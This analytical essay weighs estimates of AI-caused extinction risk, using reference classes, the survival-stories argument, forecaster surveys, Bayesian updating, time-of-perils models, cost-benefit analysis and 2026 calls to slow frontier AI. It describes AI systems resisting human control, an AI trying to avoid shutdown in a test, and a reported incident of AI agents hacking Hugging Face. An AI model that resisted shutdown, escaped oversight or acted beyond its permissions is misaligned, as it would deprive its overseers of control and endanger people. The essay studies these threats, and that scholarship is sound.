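Freitas-Groff examined what past cases suggest about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most kinds of mental work. He collected several reference classes and estimated the risk over ten years, over fifty years and per event. The table gives his fifty-year figures for extinction.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest and highest |
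|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.06% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Present AI systems | 0.07% | Not usable | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0 to 0.06% |

His geometric mean for present AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in the class, which is impossible for an average, so the table omits it. He considers that class uninformative anyway, because AI has caused so few recorded deaths. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trend in such deaths would describe present technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

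Across classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Most of the underlying figures give the risk once AGI exists, so someone who doubts that it will arrive soon should reduce them.

The estimate for inventions uses the same rule as Ord's estimate for decisive events, 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of threatening inventions that humanity has survived. Grouping these inventions into nine broad categories gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance of extinction from the next one. The chance falls to 1/164, or 0.6%, if 81 inventions are counted separately. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too high because the rule uses no information about AI and starts from an even chance of extinction.

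For species, he starts with the large animal species that humans encountered as they spread around the world. About half went extinct soon after humans arrived. That suggests a risk of 50%, but humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaged over all eight, the figure is 6.25%. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. The same extinctions therefore give an estimate 450 times higher for a reader who thinks AGI would resemble humans than for one who thinks it would resemble a typical clever primate.

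Freitas-Groff also has to decide how quickly AGI would act, since humans caused hardly any extinctions in their first fifty years. He gives half the weight to the possibility that AGI would be equally slow. The other half goes to the possibility that its speed depends on how much computation it performs, in which case it could match the whole human record within fifty years. (His text gives an average of 8.2% where his summary has 6.7%.)

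Whether the species or the inventions look more dangerous depends on the kind of average. With the arithmetic mean, the species look 1.7 times as dangerous as the inventions. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, the inventions look five times as dangerous as the species. Small estimates lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. For example, 50% and 0.1% have an arithmetic mean of about 25% but a geometric mean of about 2%.

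The arithmetic mean is the better choice for a reader who is unsure which comparison is right. If there is a 10% chance that AGI would affect humans as humans affected large animals, this alone contributes a 5% chance of extinction, however low the other estimates are. The estimates for both classes exceed the threshold of 0.1% a century whichever average is used.

Known extinction threats fall far below it, but they are a poor test of the claim, because giving AI their average risk assumes that AI is no worse than they were. The comparison also depends on whether risk is measured per event or over fifty years. For these threats, the average risk per event is 0.12%, about 23 times the risk over fifty years, because events such as large asteroid impacts are rare and most fifty-year periods contain none. If the arrival of AGI is a one-time transition, the figure per event is the better comparison.

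Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of the world's resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These are much higher than his estimates for extinction. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, should lie between the two ranges. A speaker who means loss of control therefore needs different evidence from one who means extinction.

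### The argument from powerful AI to the destruction of humanity

Reference classes do not explain how a catastrophe would happen. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

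If both premises are true, humanity is destroyed, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of them. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways a premise could fail, which they call survival stories.

A technical plateau means that scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Some researchers argue, for example, that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may last for decades but are unlikely to last for the few thousand years they consider. They also think millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous, so a barrier to superintelligence might not prevent the danger.

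A cultural plateau means that humanity bans the research. People who expect to profit from AI and fear that their rivals will continue would have to agree that it is dangerous. A serious accident might persuade them, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and are not banned, and none of the examples shows that a ban could last a thousand years.

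In the third story, alignment, powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy people. Indifference to people would be enough. Yet almost any goal requires resources that people also use, and a system may resist human control because control gets in the way of its goal. Developers also have little reason to stop at indifferent systems. If a powerful AI left the Earth to study mathematics, its makers would try to build one that stayed and worked for them.

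The fourth story is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every method can fail, for example because a supervisor is tired or an off switch is faulty. Keeping the total risk below 5% for 3,000 years would require the chance of a fatal failure to stay below about 1 in 58,000 a year. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new dangers appear before the safeguards catch up.

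They treat the stories as layers of protection and multiply together the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance of success that each of five imaginary people gives to each story.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
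| Places most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Places most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The optimist's chance of *survival* is only about three times the pessimist's, not 6,561 times as Cappelen and colleagues say. They think the optimist's confidence is unreasonable given the problems with each story, and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to get the risk below 5%.

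The method requires optimists to explain how humanity will survive, but it can't supply the probabilities. The result also depends on how many layers one lists and how the risk is spread over time. With 50% for each layer, a fifth would halve the risk to about 3%, and Cappelen and colleagues mention other possibilities that they do not count separately, such as rival AI systems that keep each other in check. A risk of 6.25% spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 0.2% a century, only about twice the threshold. If most of the danger comes during the transition to powerful AI, however, nearly all of the risk could fall in the century of that transition.

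Uncertainty about the layers has an effect that is easy to miss. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and argues that we more probably than not live in a world where it is below 3%. This can be true even when the average risk is higher. Suppose each of the four layers is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the risk is below 1%. Yet the average over all 16 is still

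0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

because a few combinations are very dangerous. If the layers are strong or weak together, the average rises to about 33%. This might happen if the same competition between companies weakened every safeguard.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI behind both premises. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control, much as they control electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

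Their argument depends on distinguishing between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. A sudden advance in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in products or adoption. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of improvement because mistakes on real roads can kill people. A program made by the company Epic to detect sepsis did well in the company's own tests, but hospitals that used it found that it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

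Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that tests show how useful AI is. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge more than the judgement lawyers need. An AI system could therefore improve greatly on tests without gaining much power in the world.

This is a good objection to inferring imminent catastrophe directly from better test results. It is weaker against the two-premise argument, because a forty-year delay matters little over thousands of years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they do not try to predict that far ahead. They argue that people will be better able to prepare for what follows once the world they describe has arrived.

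Narayanan and Kapoor also present their view as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could agree that AI will most likely develop as electricity did and still see a 10% chance of something far more dangerous. To rule that out, they would need to show that slow adoption and human control are very likely to last.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that AI spreads slowly, that its progress has limits, and that people can control advanced AI without aligning its goals with their own. The last claim matters most for extinction. Highly capable AI can remain a tool if control is enough, but otherwise slow adoption might only postpone the danger.

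On deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and that society can influence this. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers, and governments could track dangerous materials. Such measures could stop many attacks, but they would do less against an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

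Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, likewise want researchers to focus less on the worst possible consequences and more on how people and institutions actually use AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a related objection, which it calls the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. There should be more such chances if AI spreads slowly, but each helps only if people notice the problem and can still act.

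### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probability estimates themselves. They say a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable theory, or judgement backed by a good record. Past cases and theory are both available for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur.

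Nothing similar exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions and earlier industrial revolutions are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This directly challenges Freitas-Groff's method. He replies that the classes are a starting point and at least show which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He is right about that, but the range still runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so the classes do little to narrow the estimate.

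A forecaster's record is no substitute, because it tells us little about whether they exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is more accurate by the Brier score, a standard measure. If they forecast the same events, it would take roughly 100,000, but no one has a record that long either.

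They suspect that most of the errors make the estimates too high. People who believe that AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These are reasons to discount high estimates, but they don't show by how much.

A reader, Aryeh Englander, made the best short reply in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where Narayanan and Kapoor first published the essay. He asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress well. This works for forecasts of progress over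 the next few years, but not for forecasts of extinction.

The objection therefore weakens any precise estimate of the risk, including a very low one. It does not require people to act as if the risk were zero, and claiming that the risk is above 0.1% takes much less precision than claiming that it is 10%.

### What people currently estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants about AI in the 2022 tournament that supplied Clancy's figures for pathogens. The table compares their answers with more recent statements by individuals that Axios reported in September 2026.

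| Who answered | What the number refers to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, top quarter 1% or more |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% |
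| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

Only the first two rows come from groups that answered the same question. The others are statements by prominent people, which journalists quote partly because the numbers are alarming. Amodei's 25% could include outcomes in which most people survive, so it can't be compared with Hubinger's figure. Hubinger's "over 10%" is also not close to the experts' 3%, because his estimate covers only ten years while theirs runs to the end of the century.

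The superforecasters are the most sceptical group in the table, yet their median is equivalent to about 0.5% a century, more than four times the threshold. If they are right, the danger from AI is probably greater than any natural danger humanity has faced. But at least a quarter of them gave answers close to zero, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models. The median therefore shows that people outside a worried minority also expect an unusual risk, but it does not measure that risk.

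A survey of AI researchers can show only what they believe, even if the sample is large and representative. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field, but critics say that those who answered may differ from those who did not.

### What recent progress can show

The tournament took place before most of the progress that now worries people. In September 2026, Axios reported that the most advanced systems had improved greatly within a year at working without supervision, attacking computers and speeding up AI research. All three improvements make a technical plateau less likely, at least in the near future. The third also bears on whether AI research has a precedent, although the calculation above shows that research can speed up a good deal while people still limit its pace.

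Greater ability is much weaker evidence for the second premise, that powerful AI would destroy humanity. Evidence on that premise has to concern what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and says most people could die as a result. He knows the subject well, but this is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist.

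An incident in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes is evidence that alignment has failed in that system. But if the developers notice and stop it, the incident is also some evidence that oversight works, and it may make people more willing to accept restrictions. A small incident that developers notice late would be more worrying than a larger one that they catch at once.

The economic evidence so far looks more ordinary. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote in their later essay, agrees with them that American growth is about average and that unemployment is below 5%. But he regards AI as abnormal in security, because even its developers do not know all of its dangerous abilities in advance. Both judgements can be true, because an economy can look normal until a catastrophe happens.

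### A worked update

Suppose a reader begins with a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The reader then decides that all the evidence taken together is 30 times as probable if this will happen as it is if it won't. The odds become

1/999 × 30 = 30/999

which is a probability of about 3%. The table shows the result for other priors, and the last column shows what happens if the reader mistakenly counts the same evidence twice.

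| Prior | After a factor of 30 | After counting the factor twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 61% | 98% |

The lowest of Freitas-Groff's overall estimates is 1 in 10,000, while the estimate based on nine categories of threatening inventions is 1 in 20. Two readers who started from these figures and agreed about all the evidence would still end up at 0.3% and 61%, so it would be more useful for them to debate the reference class than the latest news.

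Few people would count one piece of evidence twice on purpose, but they can easily do so when it reaches them by different routes. Suppose a laboratory test shows that an AI system tries to avoid being switched off, and ten experts then issue warnings because of it. If the reader gives each warning a Bayes factor of 2 and multiplies, the warnings alone contribute

2¹⁰ = 1,024

which would lift a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 51%. But the experts are all reacting to one test. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

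combined factor = factor for the first × factor for the second, given the first

Once the reader has taken the test into account, the ten warnings would be about equally probable whether or not AI will cause extinction. Each then has a factor close to 1, and together they add almost no further evidence. A warning should count separately only to the extent that it draws on something the reader has not yet considered, such as unpublished results or a better understanding of the test. People can also become too confident that AI is safe by making the same mistake, such as treating ten reassuring articles about one study as ten findings.

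A factor of 30 is also hard to reach through progress in AI alone. Suppose the reader thinks extremely powerful AI has a 50% chance of appearing this century even if humanity survives. Its appearance would then be at most twice as probable if AI will cause extinction, so it could supply a factor of at most 2. The remaining factor of 15 would have to come from evidence about the goals of such systems and the safeguards against them, which is much scarcer than evidence about their abilities.

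With the full factor of 30, any prior above about 1 in 26,000 puts the risk from AI over the threshold of 1 in 870. With a factor of 2, the prior must be above about 1 in 1,700. All of Freitas-Groff's figures for earlier inventions are above 1 in 1,700. So is his average of 0.12% per event for known extinction threats, but his fifty-year figures for those threats are not.

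## Deciding what follows from an unprecedented risk

A reader whose estimate of the risk from AI exceeds the threshold of 1 in 870 per century can say that the danger is probably unprecedented. That alone does not show that the danger is high, that it deserves more effort than other problems, or that it calls for urgent or exceptional measures.

Calling the risk high requires an absolute figure and something to compare it with. An extinction risk of 0.2% a century would pass the threshold for being unprecedented. Spread evenly, that is 1 in 50,000 a year, or 160,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so someone could accept that the extinction risk is unprecedented and still worry more about them. At 10% a century, the expected toll would be about 8 million deaths a year, more than road accidents cause.

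Priority also depends on how much an effort would achieve, since a smaller danger may be much easier to reduce. It depends, too, on what would be lost in a catastrophe. The comparison with traffic counts only people now alive, but many who give priority to preventing extinction do so because extinction would also rule out all later generations.

### Why a high risk can make survival worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this appeal to the future sits badly with a high estimate of the risk. He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is then

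v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1% it comes to 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain the value of this century and the expected value of all those after it, which together make v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

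f × r × v/r = f × v

The formula no longer contains the risk, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

A value of 0.1v is still very large, since it equals ten years of life for everyone on Earth. But it is not astronomical, so tiny reductions in the risk are worth little. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth less than one year of one person's life.

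Thorstad tries several changes to the model. Measuring the cut in percentage points makes reducing a high risk look even less valuable, because removing one point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of a cut, but mostly when the risk is low. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 500v at 0.02%. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century is worth only 45v if it starts at 20%.

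The result changes dramatically if the danger is temporary. Let r be the risk this century and r₂ the risk in every later one. Surviving this century is now worth v/r₂, so the cut is worth

f × r × v/r₂

With f at 10% and r at 20%, that is 2v if the later risk is 1% a century and 200v if it is 0.01%. The table also shows what happens if the risk stays at 20% for longer before it falls.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
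|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

A high present risk supports placing astronomical value on reducing it only if the time of perils hypothesis is also true. This is the claim that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a lasting low level. The fall also has to come soon. In Thorstad's example, a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of reaching Monday and good reason to spend heavily on safety. A person who faces the same daily risk for a year has about 1 chance in 10^35 of surviving, and might as well enjoy the time left.

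Evidence that a present risk is unprecedented can't show that the risk will fall, because the present may be the start of a permanently dangerous era.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In a later paper, he says more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. He doubts it basically because people who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

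Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and works through one example, greater unity between countries. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. That might make prevention twenty times as important to it, but the risk has to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. The comparison is rough, because a government with twenty times the motive could conceivably reduce a risk by much more than a factor of twenty, though nobody has shown how.

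In Aschenbrenner's model, a rich society's spending on safety eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who estimate a high risk mostly fear new technology, including some developed for safety. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards the Earth. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

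Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence could presumably reach Mars, and so could someone carrying an engineered disease. Thorstad may underestimate the protection against disease, since colonists in sealed buildings, months from Earth, would have a good chance of surviving many epidemics, though a much smaller chance of surviving a hostile AI.

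He deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses that argument in reply. The risk from superintelligence could end once people survive the transition to it, and a safe system with a lasting advantage over every rival, which Bostrom calls a singleton, might then suppress the other risks. The post accepts that the suppression would have to be permanent, and gives a 5% to 10% chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

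Even 5% makes a great difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

(0.05 × 200v) + (0.95 × 0.1v) ≈ 10v

which is a hundred times its value if the danger is certain to last. For the cut to be worth less than v, the chance of lasting safety would have to be below about 0.5%. Showing that the arguments for such safety are inconclusive doesn't justify a figure that low.

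The calculation assumes that this century is equally dangerous in both cases. But the competence that would make later centuries safe might already be reducing the risk now. If the present risk is only 2% in the case where safety follows, there is less risk to cut in the case that matters, and the total falls from about 10v to 1.1v.

The value of reducing AI risk also depends on whether superintelligence would remove the other dangers or only stop being one itself. Ord puts the risk at 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If the AI risk ends this century but the pandemic risk continues at the same rate, cutting the AI risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, is worth about 0.3v. If superintelligence also brings the total risk down to 0.01% a century, the same cut is worth nearly 100v.

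Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a similar point about biology. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, saving a year of life cost $18 to $50, assuming nothing else wiped out humanity for a million years. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme works only in the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

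Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's calculation that removing a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk is worth 100 million lives. The calculation assumes a future of a billion years, so the reduction has to apply to the risk over all that time. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (he gives 1.6). Starting from a risk of 20% per century, this seemingly tiny reduction would require making every century about 100,000 times safer, which no present government could promise.

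Hoping for a benign singleton is also risky, because such an agent could lock in its makers' values. If those values were bad, the lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Spending now or investing for later

Even a danger that deserves priority need not call for spending now. MacAskill points out that money invested at 5% a year above inflation grows by a factor of

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

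in 200 years. Someone who cares equally about all generations, and expects humanity to last for a very long time, loses little by waiting and may be able to do far more good later. MacAskill uses his doubts about the hinge of history to support this case for investing.

A high risk of extinction does little to weaken the case for investing money to spend later. At 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving 200 years, so the expected gain is still about 11,000-fold. The case is weakened more by the possibility that money won't be able to buy later what it can buy today. If a dangerous period lies ahead and people must influence it beforehand, money that becomes available afterwards will be too late to help.

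Suppose that in every year there is a probability h that the opportunity to act disappears. The expected amount of money available in time after t years is the original sum multiplied by

(1.05 × (1 − h))^t

The expected sum grows with time if h, the annual chance that the opportunity vanishes, is below about 4.8%, and shrinks if h is higher. At 4.8%, there is an even chance that the opportunity will vanish within 14 years. If h is 1%, waiting 200 years multiplies the expected sum about 2,300 times, but if h is 10%, waiting 20 years cuts it to a third. Someone who expects the decisive years of AI within a decade should therefore spend now, while someone who expects them in a century has reason to invest, at least for a while.

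The figure of 17,000 also makes investing look better than it is. If the cost of influencing events rises along with the economy, the fund's share of the world economy is the better measure. That share grows only about sevenfold in 200 years if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point. The fund must also last two centuries without anyone confiscating the money or spending it on something else.

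The chance to learn more is a separate reason to wait. In an example from MacAskill, a person has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, which is worth 1 unit, and a successor would have an 80% chance. The person should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to let the successor decide. People can partly avoid the choice between acting now and waiting by funding research now into which measures work.

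How urgently someone should act on an unprecedented risk depends on their position as well as on when they live. MacAskill notes that a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present influential. A government can act on nuclear weapons or laboratory safety at once, so the case for building up a fund to spend later hardly applies to it.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

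Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths without asking whether the danger is unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies standard cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. It concludes that the United States should spend much more on preventing them, even if future generations count for nothing.

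They take most of their risk figures from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over a century. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% a decade at a constant rate. Such a disaster would kill at least five ninths of a world population of 9 billion. An American alive today would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a road accident.

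Shulman and Thornley list measures they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They assume these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. They then use the value of a statistical life, which officials derive from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or what extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one.

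| Assumption | Cautious case | More favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk over a decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the lives saved | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Value divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

About 80% of the benefit in the cautious case goes to Americans already alive. The table leaves out everyone in other countries.

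The conclusion depends on the assumed fall in the risk, which Shulman and Thornley call plausible but do not fully defend. To break even in the cautious case, the measures must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is one thirtieth of the risk if it is 1.85% a decade, but a third if it is a tenth of that. The result therefore depends on the risk estimate, and more than half of the assumed 17% comes from AI, so the objection that nobody can put reliable probabilities on an AI catastrophe applies here too.

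Combining the measures in one package also hides large differences between them. The package's own rough costing assigns about $300 billion to biological dangers and at most $10 billion to AI. On the cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself by removing about 1/700 of the assumed AI risk, while the biological spending would have to achieve far more.

The proposed biological measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event, because Covid is a precedent for the danger they address. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad occur about once a century, their yearly probability is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

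Governments can justify many measures against a risk without claiming that it is unprecedented. The spending is worthwhile if the risk is large enough and the measures are cheap enough. This doesn't make the risk a government's top priority, since other programmes may save more lives for the same money.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because the appeal to future generations would demand too much of governments. If losing those generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk. It might pay researchers to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much,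 and that governments should add measures such as refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them.

Their contrast may be too sharp. A government can give future generations some weight without giving them overwhelming weight, and many people would find it especially bad for their own generation to be the last. Cost-benefit tables also persuade officials more easily than they persuade voters. But anyone who asks for sacrifices that the ordinary cost-benefit test would reject must also defend the value of the far future, and probably the time of perils hypothesis.

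### Calls for exceptional measures

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He pointed to early signs that AI was helping to improve itself, and to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of a complete halt, he proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees, that AI companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually extend this coordination to authoritarian states.

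Some of these proposals depend far more than others on the danger being exceptional. Banks and nuclear plants already undergo outside inspection. It costs little and a company can reverse it, so even a moderate risk would justify it. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordination between rivals is a bigger step, because competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to hold back. Amodei wanted waivers from that law. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or new laws to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

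Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the plan a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown that needs both the United States and China can fail even if everyone in the industry supports it, so its expected benefit is smaller than the size of the danger suggests.

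Some critics, including the technology investor David Sacks, questioned why Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A leading company can gain from rules that keep its rivals behind, so it might issue such a warning even if the danger were modest. This possible motive makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but it has no bearing on whether outside inspection would work.

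*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts much of the diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself and to entrusting Amodei with so much power. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported the outside evaluators while warning that "a handful of entities" must not control AI. If the danger is unprecedented, that is at least as good a reason to take decisions away from a few companies as to let those companies keep making them.

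People who want to bypass ordinary checks usually argue that there isn't time for them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slow institutions are a problem if AI changes within months. But they are slow partly because they hold hearings, votes and appeals, which also restrain people who misuse an emergency.

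The risk that a new authority will be misused belongs in the same calculation as the danger it is meant to reduce. Suppose the authority would cut an existential risk from 10% to 9%, but there is a 2% chance that whoever controls it will use it to seize power permanently. It would then add roughly twice as much existential risk as it removes. These numbers are invented, but anyone who proposes such an authority should be able to explain why the chance of a permanent seizure of power is small.

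Emergency talk may also use up public trust. Suppose experts declare four successive decades uniquely dangerous, and each really does carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. The chance that all four pass safely is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

so the public would most likely see four apparent false alarms, although every warning was accurate. Nobody knows how quickly people would stop listening. Experts can limit the damage by giving the probability along with the warning, and governments can do so by setting an expiry date for each exceptional measure, so that they have to make the case again before renewing it.
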